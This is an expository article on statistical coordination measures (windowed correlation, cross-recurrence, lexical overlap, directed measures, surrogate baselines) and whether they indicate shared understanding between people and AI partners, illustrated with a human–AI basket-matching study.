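# Coordination metrics as signals of shared understanding between people and AI systems

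## What coordination measures are meant to reveal about understanding

When two people talk or work together, they pick up each other's words, time their turns to fit, look where the other is looking, or split a job between them. A coordination measure is a statistic that describes how the behaviour of two or more partners is related over time. In human pairs, researchers have linked some of these measures to comprehension and joint performance. Some cognitive scientists have proposed using the same measures to judge whether a person and an AI system understand each other.

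*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) paired people with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that takes in text and images, for a picture-matching task done by chat. One partner, the director, saw pictures of twelve baskets in a set order and described them one at a time. The other, the matcher, had the same twelve plus some decoys and had to put the right basket in each position. Each pair did this four times, with the same baskets in a new order each time. The baskets had no obvious names, so the partners had to work out descriptions between them.

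In one pair, the AI directed and a person matched. They had trouble with one basket, a deep rounded bucket with a near-black handle, because another basket looked much like it. In the second round, they exchanged ten messages about it, and the person asked four questions (what the band was like, whether it ran around the top, and whether there were tan rings or a zigzag) before typing "done". In the third round, they exchanged two messages, a description from the AI and "done" from the person.

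The AI had described a different basket, a straw one with a cat's face on the lid, and the person had put the wrong basket in place. An observer who had only the chat log, with who typed what and when, would probably have concluded that the pair had got past its difficulty, because the exchange shrank from ten messages to two. Exchanges also shrink when partners settle on a convention, a short expression for a thing that they have worked out during their interaction. Comparing the wording across rounds would have exposed the switch, but only to an observer who knew which basket was due, and who could therefore simply check the answer.

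### Shared understanding and its neighbours

Partners have shared understanding when their beliefs about the task, the referents (the things they are talking about) and each other are compatible and correct enough for them to act together. Agreeing on the same mistake does not count, as in the third round, when the person and the AI agreed on the cat basket but the task called for the bucket.

Understanding also does not require agreement. People who argue or lie still have to understand each other (Garrod and Pickering, 2004). *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (Pickering and Garrod, 2004) gives the example of two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain, who must at least mean the same two parties.

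Common ground is what both partners know and know that they both know. This condition is stricter in one respect, because two people can each have the right basket in mind without either knowing that the other does. Grounding means seeking and giving evidence that a partner has understood what was said. The person's four questions and final "done" served this purpose.

Research on teams adds two more terms. Shared mental models are knowledge that team members hold in common about the task (goals, procedures, constraints) and about the team (roles, expertise, habits). *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) says these models need not overlap completely, since a statistician and a biologist can work together well as long as each knows the other's role. Shared situation awareness is how accurately team members know the current state of the task environment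 they must both act on. A pair can know the rules perfectly and still lose track of the board, as happened in the fourth round, when the AI described a basket that the person had already placed.

Rapport and trust also differ from shared understanding, because they are attitudes. Rapport is ease and liking, while trust is readiness to rely on someone. A coordination measure may reflect these attitudes instead of understanding, so a high score could mean only that two people get on. *Investigating Conversational Dynamics* (Fusaroli and Tylén, 2015) notes that researchers have related the matching of behaviour to common ground, better joint performance and rapport.

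### In what sense an AI understands

A definition of understanding in terms of beliefs fits people more easily than language models. Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research avoid this problem by defining the word operationally: an AI agent "understands" part of the work to the extent that the representations it maintains and the actions it produces suit the team's situation. They make no claim about subjective comprehension. They also treat human mental models, machine representations and observable compatibility of action as separate possible objects of study.

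In the basket task, then, an AI matcher understands "the rabbit with feet" if it still places the right basket when the order changes, when a similar decoy lies next to it, and when the director shortens the phrase. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024), however, argues that any judgment of mutual understanding should rest on shared conceptual structure rather than language performance. One of its examples is an image classifier that would have labelled many photographs correctly even though it had learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures.

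The two positions are closer in practice than they sound, since a test that moved the wolf off the snow would reveal the classifier's lack of understanding on either view. The operational sense could become circular, though. If smooth interaction itself counted as compatible action, a coordination measure would be evidence for understanding by definition. Whether the actions were compatible has to be checked separately, for example by looking at which basket ended up in which slot.

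### Why anyone wants such a signal

That check was possible in the basket experiment because the experimenters had the answer key. The participants also rated how well their partner had understood them, but in a survey after the last round, long after the errors had happened. Ordinary work has no answer key, and quizzing people about what they think is going on interrupts the work and may well prompt them to clear up a confusion that would otherwise have continued.

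Coordination measures are meant to avoid both problems. An observer can compute them continuously from a chat log or recording, which often exists anyway, without having to question anyone. This is especially appealing when work runs for days across several people and AI agents. Everyone can open the files containing the goals and plans, but the significance of those goals and plans changes, and Lindley and colleagues argue that shared access to information does not guarantee a shared basis for action. Even a fairly noisy running indicator that the partners' understanding had diverged would be very useful in such work.

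### Coordination, coupling, alignment and synchrony

Coordination, the broadest of the four terms, means that the partners' actions fit together so that the joint task moves forward. Coupling means that the partners' behaviours are related because at least one partner influences the other. Alignment means that the partners' behaviour or wording becomes similar. (AI researchers also use "alignment" for the fit between a system's values and human ones, which is a separate subject.) Synchrony means that the partners behave similarly at the same time or with a short fixed delay.

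Synchrony can occur with hardly any coupling. In *Reciprocity and alignment*, Dumas and Fairhurst (2021) contrast salsa, where each dancer can follow the band and their steps can match even if little passes between them, with Argentine tango, where each must keep adapting to the other's moves. In the extreme case, which they call spurious coupling, similar input produces similar behaviour and the partners exchange no information. Two strangers watching the same film in different cities would show it.

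Coordination can also occur without similarity. The review *Labor division in collaborative visual search* gives the example of parents looking for their child on a crowded playground, one scanning the left side and the other the right. They would search badly if their gaze matched. In the eye-tracking experiment *Searching with and against each other*, two people searched a grid of striped patches while each saw, live, where the other was looking. Pairs took roughly half as long as a single searcher, made no more errors, and revisited each other's patches less often than two simulated searchers with no information about each other. These efficient pairs would have scored below chance on a measure of gaze similarity. Yet more overlap was associated with higher ratings of the quality of the collaboration, so it would not have been safe to treat lower similarity as better either.

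### Two theories of the link

The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's theory of interactive alignment explains why coordination might accompany understanding. It starts from priming, in which hearing a word or a construction makes a person more likely to use it next. In one experiment they rely on, a confederate of the experimenter described pictures with scripted sentences, and the real participant tended to reuse the sentence structure they had just heard to describe a different picture. Priming is automatic and doesn't require thinking about the other person's mind. It also spreads between levels of language, such as words and sentence structure, since participants copied the structure more often when the verb was also the same.

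Pickering and Garrod argue that partners who talk alike also come to have similar situation models, which are mental representations of who and what is involved, where, when and why. In their account, successful dialogue depends on this similarity. When the models don't match, partners query or rephrase, and they reason explicitly about what the other knows only as a last resort.

The theory predicts that pairs whose wording, grammar and speech rhythm converge more will understand each other better and do better at joint tasks. Fusaroli and Tylén give the example of two people who must agree on one answer. If one is "almost sure" and the other "thinks" it could be something else, they can't tell who is more confident unless they share a way of expressing confidence.

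The step from words to situation models is the weak one, because the priming experiments mostly show similarity spreading from one level of language to another, and a situation model is not a level of language. Branigan's commentary, *Full alignment of some but not all representations in dialogue*, argues that partners can match their linguistic representations fully but their situation models only in part, because evidence about the other's model is indirect and comes through language. In Pickering and Garrod's own transcripts, for example, two players in a maze game both said "two along", while one was counting boxes and the other the links between boxes. Pickering and Garrod later accept, in *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication* (2006), that conversation could in principle succeed without converging wording, though they expect it would be much poorer.

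The rival theory, interpersonal synergy, takes its central idea from the study of movement. *Interpersonal Synergies* (Riley, Richardson and colleagues, 2011) identifies two marks of a synergy. The first is dimensional compression, in which parts that could vary independently vary together, so fewer quantities are needed to describe the whole. The second is reciprocal compensation, in which one part adjusts to make up for a change in another. For example, if two people are carrying a wardrobe and one lifts an end too high, the other raises the opposite end to keep it level.

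*Dialog as Interpersonal Synergy* (Fusaroli, Rączaszek-Leonardi and Tylén, 2013) extended the idea to conversation, where speakers often take complementary roles. Questions call for answers, offers call for acceptance or refusal, and a waiter takes the order that a customer gives. A waiter who aligned fully with the customer would also give an order instead of taking one.

According to the synergy theory, good pairs develop roles and routines that suit the task, and these routines appear in the conversation as a whole, regardless of who says which part. On this view, similarity between partners helps when the task calls for it. Fusaroli and Tylén tested synergy against the alignment theory, and included as a control the hypothesis that each person's own consistency explains performance, independent of the interaction. Their results, from pairs making joint decisions about what they had seen,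 favoured synergy.

The choice of theory changes what an observer should count. In another basket pair, a person directed and the AI matched. When the person gave a short description of a rabbit basket, the AI repeated most of it and added details. Human matchers mostly typed "done" or "got it". Taken at face value, interactive alignment theory treats the repetition as the better sign of understanding, while synergy theory favours "done", provided the matcher has found the basket by then.

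### The inference in four premises

Rane and colleagues suggest that synergy measures might help evaluate whether people and AI systems share concepts, because one such measure predicted how well human pairs did at a cooperative task. They also propose complexity matching, which they describe as a measure of information exchange between two complex systems. Complexity matching rose in friendly conversations and fell in arguments, but people who argue can understand each other perfectly well, so it may have reflected how friendly the conversation was rather than shared understanding.

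To get from a good coordination score to the conclusion that a person and an AI understand each other, four premises have to hold:

1. The measure picks up real coupling, and not two partners reacting alike to the same screen or the same task.
2. In human pairs, coupling tracks understanding.
3. That link carries over when one partner is an AI.
4. The link survives when the AI can produce coordination cheaply, or when its developers have trained it to.

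Studies of human pairs can settle the first two for people, but not the others. The link between coordination and understanding might not hold for AI partners, even if no one is trying to produce a good score. Both theories base the link on how people work. One attributes it to priming between minds of the same kind, and the other to partners noticing and compensating for each other's slips. In the basket task, GPT-5.2 received the full history of both partners' messages, so it could reuse an old phrase whether or not the phrase still identified the right basket.

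Coordination that takes little effort is a further problem, because a signal is informative only if it is harder to give without understanding than with it. A person who types "got it" has usually looked at the baskets first. Zeng and colleagues suggested in their instructions that the AI confirm when necessary, but it confirmed routinely, whether or not it needed to.

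## How coordination is computed from gaze, movement, messages and words

To compute a coordination measure, a researcher first turns what each partner did into a series of numbers or labels. A video becomes one number per frame for how much each person moved. An eye-tracking recording becomes a list of the objects a person looked at, and a chat log may become just a list of who sent each message. Information lost at this stage cannot affect the score. In the basket task, for example, a list of who typed when doesn't record which basket the AI described, so no statistic computed from it can directly show that the AI described the wrong one.

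### Movement and physiology

Heart rate, skin conductance and body movement are all recorded as series of numbers that change continuously. To measure movement, many researchers use motion energy analysis, in which software calculates how much of the picture changes from one video frame to the next in the area around each person. Researchers can compare two partners' series using a correlation, which runs from −1 (one falls whenever the other rises) to 1 (they rise and fall together). However, a single correlation over a whole conversation misses reactions that come a second or two late and doesn't show when the partners were coordinated and when they weren't.

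Windowed cross-lagged correlation deals with both problems by cutting the recording into short windows and trying out a range of delays in each. Behrens (2020), in *Physiological synchrony in the context of cooperation*, sets out the procedure:

1. Take the same window, say the first 30 seconds, from both partners' series and correlate the two pieces.
2. Shift one partner's piece slightly later and correlate again. Repeat this up to a maximum lag, then do the same in the other direction.
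3. Move on to the next window and start over.
4. Reduce the resulting grid of correlations, which has a row for each window and a column for each lag, to one score.

The correlation in each cell of the grid is

$$r(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{(x_t-\bar{x})(y_{t+\tau}-\bar{y})}{s_x s_y}$$

where *x* and *y* are the two partners' series, *T* is the number of measurements in the window, τ is the lag, and the bars and *s* stand for the mean and standard deviation of each piece. Because the formula subtracts the means and divides by the standard deviations, only the shape of the two curves matters. If one person's heart rate goes 62, 64, 66 and the other's goes 91, 95, 99, the correlation is exactly 1, although the second heart beats much faster and speeds up twice as much.

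*Reduced nonverbal interpersonal synchrony in autism spectrum disorder independent of partner diagnosis* divided films of five-minute interactions into 30-second segments and shifted the series against each other in steps of a tenth of a second, up to five seconds each way. This produces 101 correlations per segment and, with ten segments, about a thousand per interaction.

Researchers differ in how they combine a thousand correlations into one score. In the autism study, they averaged the absolute values, so a partner who moves whenever the other stops raises the score as much as one who moves at the same time. This is reasonable if taking turns counts as coordination, but readers can't tell from the final score which of the two happened.

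Behrens instead looks for a peak in each window, a correlation higher than those at slightly shorter and longer lags, and averages the peaks. The method uses peaks because two people who do nothing have nearly flat signals, which can correlate highly at every lag, whereas a reaction to something the partner did should show up at a particular delay. The flat signals would have to share a slow drift to correlate this way, since pure noise around a flat line doesn't correlate.

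A third option is to measure how much of the time the partners were in synchrony, regardless of how strongly. Schoenherr, Paulick and colleagues (2019), in *Identification of movement synchrony*, distinguish these frequency scores from strength scores and note that different methods have given different results on identical data. For example, a pair that is loosely synchronized throughout may score higher on average strength than a pair with several tight bursts and nothing in between, but lower on frequency. These rankings may be reversed, depending on where the researcher sets the threshold for a burst.

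Motion energy also leaves out which part of the body moved and in what direction. Schoenherr and colleagues give the example of a therapist who nods shortly before the patient shifts in the chair, which counts as movement synchrony. A high score therefore means that two people moved at related times. It doesn't show that they made the same gesture, let alone that one person's movement meant something to the other.

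Several things raise the score without any change in how the partners relate. A trend that both series share, such as two people gradually settling down, produces correlation by itself. Searching a wider range of lags makes high peaks more likely, in unrelated pairs as well as real ones. Shorter windows contain fewer measurements, so their correlations vary more and their peaks are higher. In the studies that Schoenherr and colleagues list, windows range from about a second to ten minutes, and there is no agreed standard.

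### Gaze and other categories

Correlation doesn't work when the series is a list of names, such as lamp, chair and dog, because names can't be averaged. Cross-recurrence analysis can handle such a list because it only checks whether two entries match. It compares every entry in one partner's series with every entry in the other's, including entries from different times, and marks each match as a dot on a grid called a cross-recurrence plot.

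Richardson and Dale (2004), in *Looking To Understand*, used it to study whether listeners who follow a speaker's gaze understand more. Every 33 milliseconds, their eye tracker recorded which of six pictures of television characters a person was looking at. A miniature version of such data, with three pictures and eight time steps, is small enough to work through by hand:

| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
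|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | A | A | B | C | C | A | B | B |
| Listener | C | B | A | A | B | C | C | A |

In every column, the speaker and listener are looking at different pictures, so the match at zero lag is 0 of 8. At a lag of two steps, the speaker's look at each step is compared with the listener's look two steps later. The speaker's first six looks and the listener's last six are both A A B C C A, so the match is 6 of 6, which means the listener is following the speaker two steps behind.

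Repeating this comparison at every lag gives the lag profile. At lag τ, its value is

$$RR(\tau) = \frac{1}{N-\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{N-\tau}[x_t = y_{t+\tau}]$$

where *N* is the length of the series and the square bracket is 1 if the two looks match and 0 if they don't. A clear peak shows that one partner's looks tend to follow the other's at a fairly constant delay, which in Richardson and Dale's recordings was 1,650 milliseconds. The height of the peak depends on that constancy. Wallot and Leonardi (2018), in *Analyzing Multivariate Dynamics Using Cross-Recurrence Quantification Analysis*, point out that when the delay varies a lot, the matches spread over many lags and there may be no visible peak, even if the listener follows every look.

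Coco and Dale (2013), in *Cross-Recurrence Quantification Analysis of Categorical and Continuous Time Series*, describe another way to get the same profile. For each lag, they build a table with a row for each thing the speaker might look at and a column for each thing the listener might look at, and count how often each combination occurs. The matches are on the diagonal. Partners who divide up a scene would repeatedly fill the same off-diagonal cells, a pattern that a profile of matches alone would miss.

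### What the whole-plot recurrence rate leaves out

Many studies report a single recurrence rate for the whole plot, which is the number of dots divided by the number of comparisons. In the example, the speaker and listener each look at A three times, and each pairing of their looks at A produces a dot, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 dots. B gives 3 × 2 = 6 and C gives 2 × 3 = 6. The total is 21 dots from 8 × 8 = 64 comparisons, so the recurrence rate is 21/64, or about 33%.

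That calculation used only how often each person looked at each picture. It never used the order. The same is true of any categorical series, as long as the analysis compares single entries and covers the whole plot:

$$RR = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}[x_i = y_j] = \sum_{c} p_c q_c$$

Here *p* is the share of time steps the speaker spends on category *c*, and *q* is the listener's share. In the example, the recurrence rate is 3/8 × 3/8 + 3/8 × 2/8 + 2/8 × 3/8 = 21/64, as before. Shuffling the listener's eight looks would not change the shares, so it would not change the recurrence rate.

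This seriously limits the recurrence rate as a measure of coordination. Two people who each spend three quarters of the time on picture A and the rest on picture B get a recurrence rate of 62.5%, whether they look at the same picture at every moment or only half the time, which is the minimum possible with those shares. A high rate shows only that they favoured the same things. Shuffling the data, a common way to estimate the value expected by chance, doesn't help because it leaves the rate unchanged.

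The 33% is useful only as a baseline for the lag profile, because it is the average match that a shuffled listener would reach at zero lag. Compared with that, 0 of 8 at zero lag is low and 6 of 6 at two steps is high.

### Line measures

When the listener goes through the same sequence of pictures as the speaker, the dots on the plot line up diagonally, because both time indices advance together. In the example, the six matches at a lag of two form one such line. A second line, of two dots, appears where the speaker's A B at steps 6 and 7 happens to match the listener's A B at steps 4 and 5. The other 13 dots are isolated.

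Researchers compute three common measures from these lines. Demir, Cohen and colleagues, in *Exploration of the Impact of Interpersonal Communication and Coordination Dynamics*, give their formulas. Determinism is the share of dots that belong to a line:

$$DET = \frac{\sum_{l \ge l_{min}} l\,P(l)}{\sum_{l \ge 1} l\,P(l)}$$

where *P(l)* is the number of lines that are *l* dots long, counting an isolated dot as a line of length one, and the minimum length is usually two. In the example this is 8/21, or 38%. The longest line is simply the length of the longest matching sequence, here six. Entropy describes how varied the line lengths are:

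$$ENTR = -\sum_{l \ge l_{min}} p(l)\ln p(l)$$

where *p(l)* is the share of lines that have length *l*. It is zero when all lines are equally long. The example has one line of six and one of two, so each length has a share of one half and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69.

Unlike the recurrence rate, these measures depend on the order of the listener's looks. The table compares the original listener with two others who look at each picture just as often.

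| Listener's looks | Recurrence rate | Match at a lag of two | Determinism | Longest line | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C B A A B C C A (original) | 21/64 | 6/6 | 8/21 | 6 | 0.69 |
| A C B C A C B A (shuffled) | 21/64 | 2/6 | 4/21 | 2 | 0 |
| A A A B B C C C (sorted) | 21/64 | 4/6 | 13/21 | 3 | 0.67 |

The sorted listener stares at each picture in turn and ignores the speaker, yet has by far the highest determinism because of the long looks. When both partners stay on the same picture for several steps, even at different times, they produce a solid block of dots, which contains many diagonals. The longest diagonal line is a better measure in this case because it correctly identifies the listener who follows the speaker, but long enough stares would make it misleading too.

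In real gaze data, the length of each look can push determinism close to 100% even without coordination. Coco and Dale ran their software on one speaker and one listener from Richardson and Dale's gaze research and got a determinism of 98.95%. Richardson and Dale's participants looked at a picture for about 500 milliseconds at a time, or roughly 15 samples. One look by each partner at the same picture therefore gives a block of about 15 by 15 dots, and 223 of these 225 dots lie on a diagonal of at least two. So two people who looked around independently, at the same pace, would also get a determinism of about 99%. An analyst can avoid this by listing each look once, whatever its length, which discards the real timing, or by requiring much longer lines.

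The measure called determinism reflects only how many matches come in runs. *Nonlinear analysis of bivariate data with cross recurrence plots* cautions that it does not really reflect how deterministic a system is, that is, whether the system's present state fixes its next one.

### Shared inactivity, and continuous data

Many behaviours are absent most of the time. Suppose a researcher codes each second of video as 1 if a person nods and 0 if not, and each person nods in 5% of the seconds. By the formula for category shares, their recurrence rate is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, nearly all of it from matching 0s. Coco and Dale recommend giving the two partners different codes for "nothing happened", so that only nods can match. The rate then falls to 0.25%.

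Two people who both nod a lot get a higher recurrence score than two people who both nod rarely. Coco and Dale show this with simulated partners, one of whom tends to copy the other a step later. When they made the first partner act more often, the lag profile rose by more than the corresponding correlation did, because correlation removes each series' average and recurrence doesn't. They consider this useful because it preserves information about how often partners do the same thing. That helps when measuring how much behaviour two people share, but it inflates the scores of talkative or fidgety pairs when measuring how closely one person follows the other.

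Cross-recurrence also works on continuous data such as body sway. Two values rarely match exactly, so the researcher sets a radius and counts values closer than that as a match. A larger radius gives more matches, and Wallot and Leonardi report the usual advice to pick one that gives a recurrence rate between 1% and 5%. A researcher who does this separately for each pair has chosen the recurrence rate, so it can't be treated as a finding.

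With continuous data, researchers often use embedding, which means grouping each value with several later ones from the same series and comparing these short patterns instead of single values. Order then affects the recurrence rate, because shuffling destroys the patterns. Embedding is much less common with categorical data, and Wallot and Leonardi consider it unjustified in many such cases.

### Messages

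Demir and colleagues used an even simpler coding for the chat log of a person and a robot (played by a hidden researcher) who searched a simulated collapsed building together. They coded each message from the person as 1 and each message from the robot as 0. This gave a single series for the pair, which they compared with itself. A dot marks two messages from the same partner, so by the same algebra the recurrence rate depends on how evenly the two partners divided the messages.

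The line measures pick up repeated patterns of turn-taking. If the partners strictly alternate, the series runs 1 0 1 0 1 0 and nearly all the dots fall on long diagonals, so determinism is close to 100%, whatever the messages contain. An AI that answers every message with exactly one confirmation, needed or not, produces this pattern. Demir and colleagues say that these measures describe the flow of an interaction and are independent of its content.

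### Groups of three or more

A cross-recurrence plot has only two axes, so a team of four needs six of them, one for each pair. Joint recurrence puts the whole team on a single plot. It starts with each person's own recurrence plot, which marks every two time steps at which that person was in the same state. *Nonlinear Dynamics in Complexity Quantification* (2022) defines the joint plot as the product of these plots, cell by cell. For three people it is

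$$JR_{ij} = [x_i = x_j]\,[y_i = y_j]\,[z_i = z_j]$$

A dot therefore appears at a pair of time steps only if each person's state is the same at both steps, though the states can differ from person to person.

This makes joint recurrence suitable for partners who divide up the work. For example, one of the two parents looking for a child on a playground checks the swings, the slide, the swings and the slide, while the other checks the sandpit, the gate, the sandpit and the gate. They never look at the same place, so cross-recurrence is zero at every lag. But at step 3 both return to where they were at step 1, and at step 4 both return to where they were at step 2. If we leave out comparisons of a step with itself and count each pair of steps in both orders, 4 of the 12 comparisons are joint recurrences. If the second parent instead checks the sandpit twice and then the gate twice, that parent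 still checks each place equally often, but there are no joint recurrences.

Unlike the whole-plot cross-recurrence rate, the joint recurrence rate depends on who does what at the same time. It does not depend on the order of events, so rearranging the moments of the search would not change the rate, as long as both parents' actions in each moment stayed together. It also reaches 100% if everyone on the team does nothing. Each additional person can only remove dots from the plot, so a rate for three people is not comparable with a rate for five.

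Wallot and Leonardi describe multidimensional recurrence, a method closely related to joint recurrence. It treats everyone's values at a given moment as one state of the group and identifies when the group returns to that state. The two methods give the same plot for categorical data when matches must be exact. They differ for continuous data because multidimensional recurrence sets one radius for the group's overall state, while joint recurrence sets one for each person. Wallot and Leonardi warn that a higher value does not necessarily mean better coordination, and that looser coupling is sometimes associated with better group performance.

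### Wording

Measures of wording usually ignore timing within the conversation and compare successive descriptions of the same thing. Zeng and colleagues used two formulas in the basket experiment. Their main one, lexical overlap, counts the content words (words like "handle" or "red", but not "the" or "with") that the current description shares with the previous one, and divides by the number of content words in the current description:

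$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\text{previous} \cap \text{current}|}{|\text{current}|}$$

The other is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of different words that the two descriptions share by the number of different words that occur in either:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|\text{previous} \cap \text{current}|}{|\text{previous} \cup \text{current}|}$$

Suppose a director first says "red wicker basket, tall handle" and in the next round says "tall handle basket". All three words of the second description were in the first, so the overlap is 3/3. Together the two descriptions contain five distinct words, so the Jaccard similarity is 3/5.

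The formulas give different scores because the director dropped two words. Lexical overlap does not penalise this, while Jaccard similarity penalises dropped words as much as new ones. This matters because people drop words when they settle on a convention. Jaccard similarity cannot exceed the length of the shorter description divided by the length of the longer one. A director who went from twenty words to six in one step could score at most 0.30, even if all six were old words.

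Suppose another director uses forty distinct content words in the first round and replaces two of them in the second. The overlap is 38/40, or 0.95. The two descriptions contain 42 distinct words between them, so the Jaccard similarity is 38/42, or 0.90. This director scores much higher on Jaccard similarity than the one who went from five words to three, even though the description is nowhere near a short agreed name. The two directors score nearly the same on lexical overlap.

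This is roughly how AI directors write. When GPT-5.2 played both roles in the basket task, its descriptions used about 450 content words a round, or about 37 per basket, and hardly got shorter. The overlap stayed above 60%. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) used Jaccard similarity in a similar game with abstract figures. By the end, pairs of GPT-5 models scored about twice as high as human pairs. The models' messages had gone from 58 words to 56, while the human pairs' messages had gone from 20 to 6.

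These two experiments also show that high overlap is a poor indicator of success. Accuracy rose from 56% to 99% among the AI pairs tested by Jones and colleagues, but fell from 92% to 77% among those tested by Zeng and colleagues. Jones and colleagues argue from this improvement, after so many early mistakes, that their pairs formed real conventions. That is a fair argument, but it rests on accuracy, not overlap. Zeng and colleagues interpret overlap only together with length, and do not regard high overlap in long descriptions as a sign of a convention.

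The meaning of the overlap also depends on whose words the formula compares. In the basket task, the same partner directed every round, so the overlap measures how consistent the director was. A director who ignored the matcher and pasted in the same text each time would get a perfect score. In the game of Jones and colleagues, the partners took turns directing, so the previous description was sometimes the other partner's. Scoring those cases separately from the ones where people repeat themselves would better measure alignment between partners.

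Both formulas miss agreement expressed in different words. If "the mouse" becomes "the rodent", that word scores zero. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tried a language model that rates how similar two descriptions are in meaning. Lexical overlap correlated at 0.82 with the model's ratings and at 0.87 with Jaccard similarity. The researchers concluded that the simple formula was good enough. It probably is across their whole corpus, but two formulas that correlate at 0.87 can still disagree about the pairs that shorten their descriptions most.

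### Who influences whom

A peak in the lag profile shows that one partner's behaviour follows the other's, but not that the other's behaviour caused it. Directed measures give slightly better evidence of causation, because they test whether one partner's past behaviour helps predict what the other will do next, beyond what the other's own past predicts.

Granger causality does this with two regressions. The first predicts partner *y* from *y*'s own recent values, and the second adds the recent values of partner *x*. The measure compares how far off the two predictions are:

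$$F_{x \to y} = \ln\frac{\text{error variance without } x}{\text{error variance with } x}$$

If *x* adds nothing, the ratio is 1 and the result is 0. If adding *x* halves the error variance, the result is 0.69. Swapping the partners gives the influence in the other direction, which may be quite different.

Transfer entropy asks the same question without assuming that the relation is a straight line, and it works with categories as well:

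$$T_{x \to y} = H(y_t \mid y_{past}) - H(y_t \mid y_{past}, x_{past})$$

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about *y*'s next state once the past on the right of the bar is known. In the gaze example, the listener's last look predicts the next one poorly. After C, the listener looked once at B, once at C and once at A. The speaker's look two steps earlier correctly predicts the listener's next look every time, so transfer entropy from speaker to listener would be high if the analyst includes a two-step delay. However, eight looks are far too few for a reliable estimate.

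Taking the partner's own past into account also helps with a bias in windowed correlation. Heart rate and movement change smoothly, so two curves can easily run in parallel for a while by chance. *Cross-Correlation- and Entropy-Based Measures of Movement Synchrony* describes windowed cross-lagged regression, which reduces this bias by comparing two regressions for each window and lag instead of computing a simple correlation.

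In *Probabilistic Modeling of Interpersonal Coordination Processes*, Soares, Pyarelal and colleagues (2024) describe a model with an adjustable level of coordination. At 0, each person's next state depends only on their own last state. At 0.5, it depends equally on both people's last states. They argue that this excludes cases like two people watching the same film in different places, because one viewer's reactions would generally not improve a prediction of the other's. Those reactions would improve the prediction if the two sat side by side and one started laughing because the other did.

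The exclusion can fail. If one viewer's stream runs two seconds behind another's, the laughter of the viewer who is ahead predicts the other's very well, although neither knows that the other exists. Similarly, if a person and an AI agent both respond to alerts on a shared dashboard and the agent is faster, its actions could predict the person's. A directed measure would then indicate influence where there was only a difference in reaction time.

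## Telling real coupling from coincidence

Two people who have never met will usually score above zero on a coordination measure, a result researchers call pseudosynchrony. Behrens attributes it to the limited ways bodily signals can behave. Everyone's heart rate varies within similar bounds, and everyone in an experiment goes through the same procedure, so any two recordings have something in common. A pair's score therefore means little until researchers compare it with a surrogate baseline, which is the measure's value on artificial data with no link between the partners. Researchers can make such data in several ways, and a baseline that accounts for one source of coincidence often doesn't account for another.

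### Signals that change slowly

Heart rate and body movement change gradually, so each measurement resembles the one before it. This property, called autocorrelation, lets two unrelated curves run in parallel for a while by chance. The ordinary significance test for a correlation doesn't account for this because it treats every measurement as independent. Dean and Dunsmuir (2016), in *Dangers and uses of cross-correlation in analyzing time series*, warn that researchers on perception and performance often rely on such correlations without justification.

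The simplest model of a slow signal is a first-order autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed fraction φ of the previous value plus a random amount:

$$x_t = \varphi x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

If two independent series have the same φ, the correlation between them varies by chance about as much as it would with this many independent measurements:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\varphi^2}{1+\varphi^2}$$

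With φ = 0.95 and 1,000 measurements, the effective sample size is 1,000 × (1 − 0.9025)/(1 + 0.9025), or about 51. One in twenty unrelated pairs would then have a correlation stronger than about 0.27, positive or negative. The ordinary test is designed for independent measurements, so with 1,000 of them its threshold for significance is only 0.06. About two thirds of unrelated pairs would have a correlation stronger than that.

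A faster camera doesn't increase the effective sample size. At ten frames per second, 1,000 measurements cover 100 seconds. Twenty frames per second would give 2,000 measurements of the same 100 seconds, but neighbouring ones would be more alike (φ would be about 0.975), so the effective sample size would still be 51.

A 30-second window of this signal has an effective sample size of only about 15, so the correlation between two people who aren't interacting would typically be around 0.2, positive or negative. Averaging the absolute correlations over many windows would therefore give them a score of roughly 0.2.

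Drift over a whole session is a worse source of false coupling. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule described a "nonsense correlation" between death rates and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England, both of which were falling. *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience* (Harris, 2020) simulated ten brain cells whose activity drifted slowly over 200 trials, and generated an animal's behaviour independently of them. The standard test found a significant relation between the two in all 1,000 simulations.

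Harris argues that two time series are correlated only if the same relation would hold across repeats of the experiment. This is a problem for monitoring one person working with one AI system, because a single session, however long, can't show that the relation would recur without further assumptions.

### Shared screens, tasks and turns

Partners may react alike because they receive the same input, as two strangers watching the same film might. *Investigating EEG Interbrain Synchrony Methods* lists shared attention and common cognitive and motor demands as confounds of synchrony between two people's brain activity. These confounds also affect gaze, movement and heart rate.

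The structure of a task can have this effect even when nothing appears on a screen. In *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony During Dyadic Joint Action Is Increased by Task Novelty*, Boukarras, Placidi and colleagues (2025) had 40 pairs of strangers grasp bottle-shaped objects at the same moment, following instructions over headphones. The rules changed from time to time, for example from giving both people the same instruction to having one lead and the other follow. Heart rates were more synchronized just after a change than when the pair repeated the task under the same rules.

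The researchers suggest that synchrony increases when two people have to learn something new together. But they point out that new tasks also change the heart rate of a person working alone. Both partners had to cope with the new rules at the same time, so two people learning them in separate rooms might have shown the same increase. Synchrony was unrelated to how well the pairs timed their grasps, and participants rated the interaction as worse after a rule change.

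Turn-taking in conversation can also make people's movements correlate. Suppose each person gestures while speaking and sits still while listening, and every turn lasts five seconds. Their movements then correlate at −1 with no delay and at 1 with a delay of five seconds. Real turns vary in length, so real correlations would be weaker, but averaging their absolute values would still count the alternation as synchrony. This is correct in one sense, because people do wait for each other to finish, but they do so whether or not they understand each other. A chat window that stays locked until the AI has replied forces the user to wait.

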